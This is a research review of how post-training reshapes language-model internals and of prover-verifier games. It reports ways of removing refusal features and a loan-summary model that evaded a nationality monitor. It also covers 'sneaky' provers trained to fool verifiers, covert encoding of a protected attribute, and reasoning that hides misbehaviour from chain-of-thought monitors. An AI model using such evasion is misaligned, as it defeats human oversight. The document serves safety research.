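The best-known case of a disconnected concept comes from *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024). They traced toxicity to individual neurons in GPT2-medium, a small model that was already old at the time.

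In a Transformer, each token has a list of activations x, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Each layer includes a bank of neurons (4,096 in GPT2-medium), and each neuron has a key vector k and a value vector v. The neuron computes a strength m = σ(x·k), where the function σ stays close to zero unless x·k is positive, and adds m·v to the residual stream. Comparing v with the vectors the model uses for its vocabulary shows which words the neuron makes more likely.

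Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe that recognised toxic comments with 94% accuracy, then searched the network for value vectors that pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe, and collected 128. Many of the vectors they inspected promoted swear words or insults. To test whether these directions affected the model's output, they subtracted them from the last layer's activations while the model continued 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. Subtracting a single value vector lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, and subtracting the probe's direction lowered it to 0.245.

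Next they trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of texts and needs no separate reward model. Each pair contains a preferred continuation y₊ and a rejected one y₋. With π₀ as the frozen starting model, DPO minimises

−log s( β log[π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)] − β log[π(y₋)/π₀(y₋)] )

where s is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred text becomes more probable relative to the starting model and the rejected text becomes less so. The judge here is simply the label on each pair. After training, the toxicity score was 0.208.

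Training hardly changed the toxic neurons. Weights throughout the network, including the toxic keys and values, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 before and after training, where 1 means an identical direction. But the toxic neurons fired less often after training, because the residual stream that reached them had moved away from the region where x·k is large. Tiny changes to many value vectors in earlier layers caused this move. Most of these vectors had shifted in the opposite direction to the residual stream. An idle neuron in GPT-2 has a strength slightly below zero, so it multiplies any change in its value vector by a small negative number. This reverses the change, and the many reversed changes add up to the shift in the residual stream.

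If the toxic neurons still worked, making them fire more easily should bring the toxicity back. Lee and colleagues took seven of these neurons, out of roughly 98,000 in the model, and multiplied their key vectors by ten. This raised the toxicity score to 0.458, about where it was before training, without changing the model's ability to predict ordinary text.

This shows that the machinery for toxic text survived, but not that DPO reduced toxicity by suppressing it. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) tests that second claim by taking the original models and setting only their toxic neurons to the activations they have after DPO. This reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of the reduction in toxicity, depending on the model, so most of the effect must come from elsewhere in the network. The training data may also have shaped what Lee and colleagues found. They produced the rejected texts by steering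 GPT-2 with their own toxicity probe, so the training pairs already matched the direction they went on to study. Pairs labelled by people might have involved other parts of the network.

### Wrappers around old abilities

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion a few months earlier in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They trained models further on examples of the desired output rather than against a judge, but many developers use judge-approved answers in the same way. Because nobody knows exactly what a large language model can do, they built small models whose abilities they could specify.

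Jain and colleagues trained a model to count how often the letter *a* occurs in a string, then trained it to count *b* instead. In some of the new data, every string contained one more *b* than *a*, so a model could get all of these examples right by counting the *a*s as before and adding one. They call this added step a wrapper. When they removed between 5 and 15 neurons from a model trained on this data, it went back to counting *a*s. A linear probe could also still read the number of *a*s from its activations. With a learning rate ten times higher and little practice at counting *b* during the original training, the old ability survived less well, and the probe became less accurate.

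They also tested small language models that wrote children's stories on request, with features such as a plot twist. They trained these models to stop writing twists and then trained them to write twists again. For comparison, they gave the same final training to a model that had never seen a story with a twist. In one variant both models began at the same point, with twists in 12% of their stories:

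| Steps of training to write twists | Model that had unlearned twists | Model that never saw twists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

Someone who only read the stories at step 0 could not have told the two models apart. The comparison is especially useful because the second model shows what it looks like when the ability is really absent, which an experiment with probes alone can't do. This makes the result easier to interpret than those of most later studies of hidden abilities.

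In the counting models, a handful of neurons formed the wrapper, while in GPT-2 the change was spread thinly over many layers. Lee and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that this spread comes from the KL penalty built into DPO, which discourages large departures from the starting model. A more recent puzzle experiment by Fel and colleagues, using a larger model, also suggests that concepts tend to survive, since fresh probes kept working throughout.

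### Truthfulness stays and refusal moves

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines two concepts that are broader than toxicity and letter counts and matter more for honesty. It studies Llama-3.1-8B and other open models, comparing each base model, which was trained only to predict text, with the instruct version that developers release after all later training. For Llama and Mistral, it also examines an intermediate version whose later training used only sample answers.

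The truthfulness direction is a model's average activation on true statements minus its average on false ones, measured on simple statements such as "The city of New York is in the United States". A probe built from the base model's direction classified statements in the instruct model with an accuracy between 81% and 99%, depending on the topic. The accuracy of a probe built from the instruct model's own direction differed by at most 3.8 percentage points. Adding or subtracting the base model's direction also made the instruct model switch its answer between "TRUE" and "FALSE", and this worked about as well as using the instruct model's own direction.

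Refusal behaved differently. The refusal direction is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Du and colleagues removed this direction from the activations to stop the instruct model from refusing harmful requests, and added it to make the model refuse harmless ones:

| Direction used on the instruct model | Refuses harmful requests after removal | Refuses harmless requests after addition |
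|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0% |
| Its own | 1% | 100% |
| The intermediate model's | 36% | 98% |
| The base model's | 95% | 8% |

The base model's direction had almost no effect, so the later training largely created the feature that controls refusal in the instruct model. But the base model already refused 21% of the harmful requests, and adding its direction to the intermediate model made that model refuse 85% of harmless ones. The later training seems to have started from a weak tendency to refuse and rebuilt it step by step.

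When Du and colleagues copied activations about a fact from the base model into the trained one, the trained model could nearly always use them. Copying in the other direction often failed. Training had preserved the old representations of facts and added new ones that the base model couldn't use.

Together, the truthfulness experiments and the shop experiment don't show that a model trained for approval always represents the truth accurately when it makes false claims. In the truthfulness experiments, the models read plain statements and labelled them, with no reason to mislead anyone. Their developers also hadn't trained them on customers' immediate satisfaction, as in the shop experiment. The missing experiment is to run the same probes on a model like the shop assistant while it writes a false answer.

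The tools for finding new concepts built by training can also produce false ones. One is the crosscoder, a network that learns a single dictionary of features for two models, such as a base model and its chat-trained version. A feature that is strong in the chat model and close to zero in the base model looks like a product of chat training. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) reports that a standard crosscoder found 3,176 such features in Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google, but that most of them only appeared specific to the chat model because of the penalty that keeps the number of active features low. With a different way of limiting that number, most of the chat-only features were genuine. So chat training does build new features, but the count depends heavily on the method.

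A model might build a representation of the judge's preferences. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues, in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, looked for one by training small models to write positive film reviews. The reward was the sum of fixed sentiment scores for the words in the text, so the researchers knew each word's value. They then trained a probe to recover these values from the activations. In three models, the rank correlation between recovered and true values was 0.02, 0.04 and 0.09, and only the last was distinguishable from chance. The probes did better at the simpler task of classifying whether a word raised or lowered the reward, with accuracies between 76% and 92%.

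In other models, trained either to be helpful or to be toxic, probes distinguished favoured from disfavoured texts at least 99.8% of the time. A language model can probably tell polite text from toxic text before anyone gives it feedback, so the feedback may not explain this accuracy. The baseline in the film-review task was a probe with random weights, but a probe on the model before RLHF would have been better. Removing the features that seemed related to the reward lowered the average reward in two of the film-review models, from 2.07 to 1.96 and from 1.95 to 1.69, and made no difference in the third. If these models had learned a representation of the judge's preferences, it was coarse and only partly responsible for their behaviour. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026) examines how training reorganises the computation behind a given preference and whether that structure can be used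 to control the model directly.

### Establishing what a model believes

To claim that a model still represents the truth but has stopped reporting it, researchers need to know what the model believes when it answers. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers rarely know this well enough to label an answer deceptive. The three became less optimistic over the course of their project.

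One difficulty is that a change of context can change what a model believes. Many experiments establish a model's belief in a neutral setting and then count a contradictory statement elsewhere as a lie. Smith and colleagues told Gemini, Google's model, in its instructions that it was Qwen, another company's model. Under questioning, it gave up this identity only when they presented strong evidence against it or used prompts close to a jailbreak. When they told it to pretend to be Qwen, the effect disappeared. They conclude that the first instruction probably changed what the model believed about itself, in which case its answers were mistaken but honest.

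Role-play causes the opposite problem, because a model may say false things without intending to deceive. In one scenario from MASK, a widely used honesty test, the model is a Secret Service agent who guards a secure facility and must answer the President's question about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded with a scene from a thriller that included descriptions of its own posture. When asked directly, most of the models tested judged most kinds of MASK prompts to be much less plausible than instructions from real users, and Gemini often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them. The same doubt applies to the shop, where a model that has learned to play an enthusiastic salesman may treat its claims as part of the role. The harm to a customer who buys the wrong phone is the same either way.

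Even when a model's false statement fools its reader, the model may have produced it by reflex, without intending to deceive. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning to summarise loan applications. The reward favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The trained model's summaries still led to the favoured decisions without setting off the monitor. The model may have planned this each time, or it may have acquired a habit of describing some applicants more critically, without internally representing that it was hiding a fact. Smith and colleagues expect it was a habit, because the training was so narrow. If so, a probe for deceptive intent could miss the behaviour even if it worked perfectly, because there would be no such intent to detect.

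Their own definition of belief uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which holds that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief to it helps predict what it will do. Someone who knows two of a system's beliefs, desires and actions can often infer the third. For example, a dog that wants food and walks to the cupboard probably believes there is food in the cupboard. An observer may be unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its desires, and its only actions in conversation are more statements. Several combinations of belief and desire can then fit everything the model has said, and there may be no fact about which of them is correct.

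This also limits what we can learn from probes. Under the intentional stance, an explicit internal representation might be enough for a belief but isn't necessary. A model could consistently behave as though a statement were false without having any single direction that marks it as false. A probe can detect lies in general only if different lies have something in common inside the network. Smith and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that is an enormous table of stored answers. Some of the answers might count as deceptive by their effects, but no classifier could find a pattern in the table that distinguishes them from the rest.

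To test whether a model is being deceptive, researchers can look for statements it knows to be false, without considering its intentions, but they still have to establish what it knows. They can also look for a chain of thought that openly describes a plan to deceive. This is usually clear evidence, but a detector tested only on such cases may fail when the model doesn't write its plan down. A third option is to train a model on invented documents to give it a chosen belief. This doesn't always work, especially when the belief is implausible, so researchers must check whether the model holds the belief, using the same uncertain methods.

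A more promising approach is to study models that act as well as talk, because their actions can contradict their claims. Researchers could give the shop assistant a budget and tell it to buy a phone with 5G. If it avoided the phone it had just recommended to a customer as having 5G, that would be better evidence that it still believed the phone lacked 5G than its answer to a multiple-choice question. Researchers would still have to check that it hadn't treated one of the two tasks as a game.

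## Training a prover against a verifier that keeps learning

The reward models in the RLHF experiments stayed fixed while the policy trained, so the policy could keep earning reward from any flaw it found in them. A developer can instead retrain the judge on the answers that fooled it, then train the policy again. Researchers call this a prover-verifier game. The policy is the prover, trained to write solutions that the judge accepts. The judge is the verifier, usually a weaker model, trained to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. If the verifier becomes hard to fool, the prover's best remaining strategy is to write correct solutions that a weak model can check.

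The game comes from complexity theory. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover makes a claim, and a limited but trusted verifier questions the prover before deciding whether to accept the claim. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that machine learning has used such games mainly for training. People may therefore read the trained prover's solutions without a verifier to check them.

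### A game between unequal players

In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained two neural networks, a prover and a verifier, to play the game on yes-or-no questions. The verifier earned reward for answering correctly, and the prover earned reward whenever the verifier answered "yes". Their rewards therefore align when the true answer is yes and conflict when it is no. A verifier is complete if some prover can convince it of every true "yes", and sound if no prover can convince it of a false one.

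In one task, each image was a ten-by-ten grid of red and blue pixels containing a small plus sign, and the verifier had to decide whether the plus was a particular colour. The verifier could inspect only part of the image, so it needed coordinates from the prover. After training, the prover sent the coordinates of the plus when the plus was the right colour. Otherwise it sent the coordinates of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier rejected that patch.

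A verifier can do well in training without checking anything, because it may be able to tell the prover's honest and dishonest messages apart by some incidental difference. To test for this, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and kept optimising either the prover or the messages themselves to get false "yes" answers. The verifier resisted both attacks almost perfectly, whereas a verifier trained with a purely cooperative prover accepted every false claim.

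The order in which the players commit to a strategy is critical. If the prover commits first, the verifier can adapt to whatever it does, and the prover's best choice is to send messages that carry no information about the answer. If the verifier knows the question when it chooses a strategy, it can choose to always answer "yes" or always answer "no", whichever is right. Every equilibrium gives a complete and sound verifier only when the verifier commits first, before it sees the question. This is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader chooses the strategy that does best against the follower's best response. Anil and colleagues found that computing this equilibrium directly required too much computation, so they updated the two networks in turn and then tested whether the verifier could withstand attack.

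### Helpful and sneaky provers

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) applied the game to written solutions of grade-school math problems. One language model plays two roles, depending on its prompt. In both roles it earns reward for solutions that convince the verifier, but the solutions must be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky role.

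Let h(x) be the helpful solution to a problem x, and let v(x, z) be the verifier's score for a solution z, between 0 and 1. Let c(x, z) be 1 if the final answer in z is correct and 0 if it isn't. The definitions become:

- Completeness: for every problem x, c(x, h(x)) = 1 and v(x, h(x)) = 1.
- Soundness: for every prover s′ in the same family as h, and every x, if c(x, s′(x)) = 0 then v(x, s′(x)) = 0.

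Completeness now requires the prover to solve every problem and convince the verifier. Soundness covers only provers of the same kind as the helpful one, because a developer only needs to trust the verifier on solutions from the models that will supply them.

They prove that if the verifier commits first, the players are in equilibrium exactly when the verifier and the helpful prover are complete and sound. If the verifier gives a positive score to some incorrect solution, a sneaky prover can raise its reward by switching to that solution. The switch would leave the verifier worse off, so a verifier that anticipates it has to stop giving that solution a positive score. A helpful prover that gets a problem wrong can likewise raise its reward by switching to a correct solution.

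The proof requires that any solution that fits the prover's role earn more reward than any that doesn't, and that among those that fit, a higher verifier score earn more. It also assumes that the prover can be any deterministic function from problems to solutions, that every problem has at least one correct and one incorrect solution, and that the verifier can reach zero loss. Real models satisfy few of these conditions, because a language model can't represent every function and samples its tokens at random, and a small verifier may be unable to avoid all errors. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will find the equilibrium. Kirchner and colleagues therefore settle for approximate versions, in which the helpful prover is usually right and the verifier resists a limited set of attacks.

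### One round of training

Both models came from the GPT-4 family and had received light extra training on mathematical text, including human-written proofs. In the main experiments, the verifier's original training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. Kirchner and colleagues added about 100,000 synthetic problems to a standard set, then split the problems evenly between the prover and the verifier so that the two never trained on the same problem.

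Each round begins with the verifier. It reads solutions from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones. Its score V can now be any number. For a correct solution z₊ and an incorrect solution z₋ to the same problem, it minimises

E[−log σ(V(x, z₊) − V(x, z₋))] + λ E[V(x, z)²]

where σ is the same squeezing function as s in the DPO loss. If the correct solution scores 2 points higher, the first term is 0.13, and if it scores 2 points lower, the term is 2.13. This term depends only on the difference between the scores, so the second one, with weight λ, keeps them centred near zero.

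The verifier then stays fixed while the prover trains by reinforcement learning, with a small KL penalty. For each problem, a program assigns the prover a role at random, and the prover writes a batch of solutions. The reward that worked best, signed relative convincingness, compares the verifier's score for each solution with the batch's mean score. A solution that scores above the mean gets the difference as its reward if its correctness fits the role, and minus the difference if it doesn't. Every other solution gets −1.

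Suppose the verifier gives four solutions the scores 2, 1, 0 and −1. The mean is 0.5, and in the helpful role the rewards are:

| Verifier's score | Score minus mean | Reward if correct | Reward if incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

In the sneaky role, the last two columns change places. A convincing error is the worst thing a helpful prover can write, but a correct solution with a score of 0 earns −1, less than the −0.5 for an incorrect solution with a score of 1. This ordering violates the theorem's conditions. Kirchner and colleagues accepted it because training went better when they put convincingness ahead of correctness.

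Before the next round, both models return to their original weights. Only the verifier's training data changes, and it now includes the latest sneaky solutions. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) explains that a trick that worked in one round therefore no longer convinces the verifier in the next. Each prover trains against a fixed verifier, as in RLHF, but the final prover's verifier has already learned from several rounds of sneaky solutions.

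### What people could judge in 45 seconds

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained the same prover with a reward for correct answers and no verifier. It became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible even when the answer was right.

They then recruited 75 people to judge solutions as correct or incorrect, with 45 seconds per solution and no calculator or scratch paper. After excluding four people who did no better than chance, they had 15,983 judgements. People were slower and less accurate on solutions from the model trained only for correctness, especially on problems the model couldn't solve reliably. According to OpenAI's summary, people made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones.

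The helpful prover became more accurate from round to round of the game, and by the end people could judge its solutions as well as the original model's. But its accuracy improved only about half as much as it did with training for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a legibility tax. They took the idea from their co-author Jan Leike, whose post *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022) defines a performance tax as the performance lost through alignment, relative to an unaligned baseline. The size of the legibility tax is uncertain because Kirchner and colleagues had no principled way to choose which version of the correctness-only model to compare with. An earlier version would have been less accurate but easier to read.

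Length may explain some of the difficulty, since nobody can study a long solution in 45 seconds. A more recent paper, *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026), takes length into account. It collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles from law-school admission tests. It gave two much weaker models progressively longer beginnings of each chain and recorded how often they then solved the problem. The chains of more accurate models tended to help less, with a correlation of −0.39, or −0.37 after adjusting for length.

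GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the twelve models but ranked eleventh in usefulness to the weaker models. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, also among the four most accurate, ranked first and third. So accuracy and legibility tend to conflict beyond grade-school mathematics too, but with large exceptions. The models differ in many ways besides accuracy, so the correlation doesn't show that training for correctness caused the differences in legibility.

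The sneaky prover's errors became subtler over the rounds. When GPT-4 graded short portions of the prover's solutions, the worst portion still scored very low, but the average score rose, which suggests the flaws were concentrated in fewer places. People also became worse at spotting the errors.

However, that last finding comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed. Only ten people took part, with a minute per solution, and they saw the rounds in order over a month. Fatigue could have caused the decline, or practice could have made it look smaller than it was. The main study had 75 people and random assignment, but it included only helpful solutions and those of the two comparison models. The evidence that the game helps people judge honest solutions is therefore much better than the evidence that errors that fool a small verifier also fool people.

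### How strong the verifier should be

The game worked about equally well with verifiers that had used between a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power (10^−3 to 10^−1.8). When the verifier had used only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that such a small model may be unable to check the solutions at all.

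When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover became accurate but its solutions were not very legible, and the verifier did not become more robust in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. They can't rule out that better training settings would have improved the results at both extremes of verifier size. The human judgements for the equal-sized verifier come from the pilot study.

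Within the workable range, larger verifiers were harder to exploit. Kirchner and colleagues trained separate provers that had only the sneaky role and shared no weights with the helpful one. Against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute, none of these provers' attacks succeeded after the initial round, even with 8,000 training steps. Against verifiers with a thousandth, two of the three types of attack kept working until round 4. The researchers do not claim that the verifier would resist every prover of the same family.

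They also tried a reward that does satisfy the theorem's conditions, where a solution that fits the role earns the verifier's score and one that doesn't earns −2. In the helpful role, the four example solutions would earn 2, 1, 0 and −1 if correct, and −2 if incorrect. But training went worse, in that the number of steps the sneaky prover needed to fool the verifier didn't rise consistently from round to round.

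The probable reason is that the two roles developed different writing styles. Since most helpful solutions were correct and most sneaky ones weren't, a verifier could score well by recognising each role's style without checking any mathematics. Even a very small classifier could tell the roles apart throughout this version of the game. With signed relative convincingness, the same kind of classifier succeeded in the early rounds but performed close to chance in the last one. The lie-detecting probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested had the same weakness as this verifier.

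In another variant, the prover had no assigned role and was rewarded only with the verifier's score. This resembles RLHF, except that the verifier was repeatedly retrained. The verifier became somewhat more robust, but people in the pilot study were no better at judging the solutions. Retraining the verifier may therefore not be enough to make solutions legible, though the study was flawed and had only ten participants, so its results aren't conclusive.

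### Did the working change, or only the writing?

Kirchner and colleagues measured texts, scores and human judgements, but not activations. They write that legibility lets a reader verify a solution while "ignoring how the prover reasoned about it", so by their own account the experiment wasn't meant to show what the prover represents.

Still, there is a reason to think the game changed more than the prover's style. The prover had no separate chain of thought, so the solution it wrote was also its working. If training makes it reorder its steps or add one it used to skip, the later steps start from different text. A long series of dependent steps has to pass through written tokens, so on harder problems some of the working must be in the text the verifier reads.

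The loss of accuracy seems to support this. A prover that had already computed the answer before it began to write could adopt any style without losing accuracy. But the loss has other possible causes. The helpful and sneaky roles share weights, which may be why the helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round. The reward also favours convincing solutions over correct ones.

An example from OpenAI's summary suggests that training changed the prover's style. The problem gives one person's age and asks for another's, which takes two multiplications to find. The original model, the prover from round 1 and the prover from round 5 all calculate 3 × 3 = 9 and then 5 × 9 = 45. The later solutions only add explanation. But the model could already solve this one easy problem, so it can't show what happened on harder ones. On a problem that the prover solved only after training, its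 computation must have changed, because it now reaches a different number. Training for correctness alone could have the same effect, so this change can't be attributed to the verifier.

Whether a model needs the text it writes seems to depend on how hard the problem is for it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on multiple-choice questions. At successive points in the chain of thought, they used a probe to predict the model's final answer from its activations, and asked another language model which answer the text had reached so far. They compared how quickly the two predictions improved. A difference near zero between these rates means the text and the internal answer develop together.

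| Model | MMLU-Redux (mostly recall) | GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

On easier questions, the probe could often find the final answer almost from the beginning, while the text still read as if the model were deciding. On harder questions, DeepSeek-R1's text kept pace with its activations, and GPT-OSS-120B's did so less closely. On the same easy questions, the probe found the answer later in smaller models built from DeepSeek-R1 than in the full-sized model, which suggests that the smaller models had more left to work out. Boppana and colleagues got similar results when they interrupted the model and made it answer immediately.

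A grade-school problem with several dependent calculations is structured like the harder questions, but it may be easy for a model from the GPT-4 family. A model doesn't always need to write down the steps of a multi-step problem. *MicroLens* (2026) uses lenses, which translate the activations at a token into the words they favour, to look for an answer before the model has written anything. When the small model Gemma-3-4B-it was given a question whose answer was Canberra, that word already ranked first at the question mark in the upper layers. The model only later wrote "Australia" in its reasoning, presenting it as an intermediate step although it had no need to write it. However, recalling a capital is a different task from arithmetic, and a single example can't show how common this is.

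Comparing the original and trained provers on the same problems could settle the question. Researchers could stop each solution after every step and make the model answer immediately, or change a number in the written working and see whether the final answer changes. If the trained prover's answers followed the altered text more often than the original's did, training would have made the text a larger part of the computation. Researchers could test for changes in the representation itself by running identical solutions through both models and comparing the activations, as Wong and colleagues did in their programming experiment. Kirchner and colleagues report none of these tests. They do show that the trained prover writes different text and therefore gives itself different inputs.

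The sneaky role complicates any claim that the game makes the prover more honest. The same weights that produce clear, correct solutions also learn to produce subtly wrong ones under a different prompt. The model can therefore get better at misleading while its helpful solutions become easier to check, and someone who saw only the helpful solutions would see no sign of this.

### Controlling which evidence a classifier uses

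A related game supports a stronger conclusion, because it controls what information the classifier receives. In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) trained an image classifier called Arthur with two programs, Merlin and Morgana, that select which pixels it sees. Merlin selects pixels that lead Arthur to the correct class, and Morgana selects pixels that lead it to the wrong one. Arthur isn't told which program selected the pixels, and it can answer "Don't know".

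Merlin and Arthur can develop a code if there is no Morgana. Suppose that pictures of boats and pictures of islands all contain both sea and sky. Merlin could show only sea when the picture contains a boat and only sky when it contains an island. Arthur would classify every picture correctly, but because both classes contain sea and sky, the information would come from Merlin's choice rather than from the pixels.

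Morgana can exploit this code by showing Arthur the sky from a picture of a boat. To avoid the error, Arthur has to answer "Don't know" whenever he sees sea or sky, and Merlin then has to show something that occurs in only one class, such as the boat itself.

Wäldchen and colleagues turn this into a guarantee about precision P, the probability that another image containing the selected feature belongs to the same class. Let a be the largest share of images in either class on which Arthur fails with Merlin's features, and b the largest share on which Morgana makes it choose the wrong class. If the two classes are equally common, then

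P ≥ 1 − a − kb / (1 − a + kb)

Both a and b can be measured on test images. With a = b = 0.1, precision is at least 0.80 when k = 1 and at least 0.65 when k = 3.

The factor k grows when Morgana is worse than Merlin at finding features, and also when the data are uneven in the following way. Suppose one class consists of six pictures with a single fish each and one picture with six pieces of fruit, while the other has six pictures with a single fruit each and one with six fish. Each individual fish occurs once in each class, so seeing one doesn't help identify the class. Merlin can still use fish to signal the first class, and Morgana can exploit this in only one of the second class's seven pictures. Nobody can yet calculate this unevenness for a realistic dataset, so Wäldchen and colleagues assume that it is modest. On handwritten digits, the measured precision always exceeded the guaranteed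 minimum, by a little when many pixels were selected and by much more when very few were.

Their most relevant experiment penalised the system for showing information it could still use. They trained a classifier on census data to accept men and reject women, and let Merlin show Arthur one feature of each person. They then penalised Merlin for showing the person's sex. Without pressure from Morgana, Merlin stopped showing sex but selected one innocuous feature for men and another for women, so the discrimination continued.

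When Arthur had to resist Morgana at least 90% of the time, this code no longer worked. With a moderate penalty, Merlin showed the person's sex again and took the penalty. With a penalty about three times as large, Merlin hid it, but accuracy fell to 45%, close to chance. The system could discriminate openly or stop discriminating, but it couldn't discriminate in secret, as the penalty alone had encouraged.

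This result depends on which other features are available. Wäldchen and colleagues removed marital status and family relationship because both correlate strongly with sex. When they kept these features, Merlin could use them to communicate sex to Arthur. Morgana can expose a code that the players invent, but not a correlation already present in the data. An auditor would also need a Morgana as capable as the developer's Merlin. The guarantee covers only two classes, and it concerns the features Arthur receives, not how Arthur represents them. The experiments also used small datasets.

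*Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth et al., 2025) adapted the game to language models that answer questions from retrieved documents. Merlin and Morgana hide parts of a document, and the model learns to answer when the remaining evidence supports an answer and to decline when it doesn't. When the evidence was misleading, the trained models' rate of wrong answers was 25 to 60 percentage points lower than the original models' and 2 to 50 points lower than that of models given ordinary training on the same task. The words that most influenced their answers also matched the relevant evidence more closely. The game therefore seems to have changed which inputs the models relied on, and not only how their answers read, but the paper did not examine their internal representations.

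### Translating a fixed solver

Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the legibility tax by letting one model solve the problem in any way and training another to turn its working into a solution people can check. Kim and Lee (2026) built such a system in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They first trained a solver only to get correct answers, then froze it. A translator receives the problem and the solver's output and rewrites that output for a verifier.

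The translator has a faithful role and a sneaky one. In the faithful role, it must keep the solver's final answer, even if that answer is wrong. In the sneaky role, it must argue convincingly for an incorrect answer, and it receives the correct one so that it can avoid it. Kim and Lee also take correctness out of the definition of completeness, so the verifier must accept the translation when the solver's answer is right, but the translator is not responsible for the solver's mistakes. They prove that if the verifier commits first, the players are in equilibrium exactly when the translator is faithful and the verifier is complete and sound. The proof uses much the same idealised assumptions as before.

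In the theorem, a faithful translator gets a higher reward for a more convincing translation even when the solver is wrong, and only the verifier's soundness prevents this from doing harm. In practice, Kim and Lee used a reward that penalizes faithful translations when the solver is wrong. A translation with an above-average score loses points in proportion to how convincing it is, and one with a below-average score gets a fixed penalty of −2. The translator can therefore never gain by defending a wrong answer, but it isn't rewarded for exposing one either.

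They trained Llama-2-7B as the solver and translator, with a verifier of 1.5 billion parameters, and measured accuracy on 1,024 grade-school problems:

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the system lost almost no accuracy. This is less impressive given that the translator's prompt contains the answer and tells it to end with it. The comparison with the ordinary game probably exaggerates the benefit. OpenAI's game preserved roughly half of the solver's improvement, which here would have given about 33%, well above the 22.3% that Kim and Lee obtained with their version of the ordinary game. Their version used different models and a modified reward, and it ended after four rounds, while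 the translator trained for eight. They also point out that the ordinary prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which may be another main cause of its low accuracy.

It is less clear whether the translations are easier to check. Kim and Lee ran no study with people and rely on sample outputs, which generally became shorter and better structured. In one sample, a library lends 42 books on one day and three times as many on the next, and the question asks for the total. The solver calculates 3 × 42 = 126, then adds 42 to get 168. The translation from the eighth round is short and tidy, but it calculates 126 and then gives the answer as 168, so a reader checking it has to supply the missing addition.

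That omission also shows how the text's function has changed. In the game that Kirchner and colleagues trained, the prover could use its written steps to reach the answer. The translator already has the answer, and in this sample the steps it wrote don't lead to it. Because the solver is frozen, the verifier's verdict can change only the translator's weights, not the solver's representations.

This design has an advantage for anyone who wants to read the solver's own reasoning, because it does not train the solver's chain of thought to look good. Kirchner and colleagues warned that such training might encourage a model to hide its intentions. But the test of faithfulness compares only final answers. If the solver reached the right number by a shortcut, the translator could write a valid derivation that the solver never used. That derivation would misrepresent how the solver found the answer,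 even though the verifier and a person would be right to accept it as a solution to the problem.

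## How pressure on answers reaches the written reasoning

Kim and Lee could leave their solver's reasoning alone because a second model wrote the text that the verifier judged. Most reasoning models use the same weights for the chain of thought and the answer, and their developers hope to protect the reasoning by showing judges only the answer. Korbak and colleagues explain that this might work because no reward then depends on how the reasoning looks. Training shapes the reasoning only through its usefulness for the answer, much as it shapes activations. If a judge penalises answers that admit to misconduct, the model could still write about the misconduct in its reasoning, where a monitor can find it.

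Early in 2025, OpenAI showed that a model trained against a monitor of its reasoning can still misbehave without its reasoning revealing this to the monitor, according to the summary in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI proposed training only against judges that can't see the reasoning. Developers have sometimes broken this rule by accident, but Drori and colleagues found that reasoning can become less revealing even when developers follow it.

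### Credit for reasoning that no judge reads

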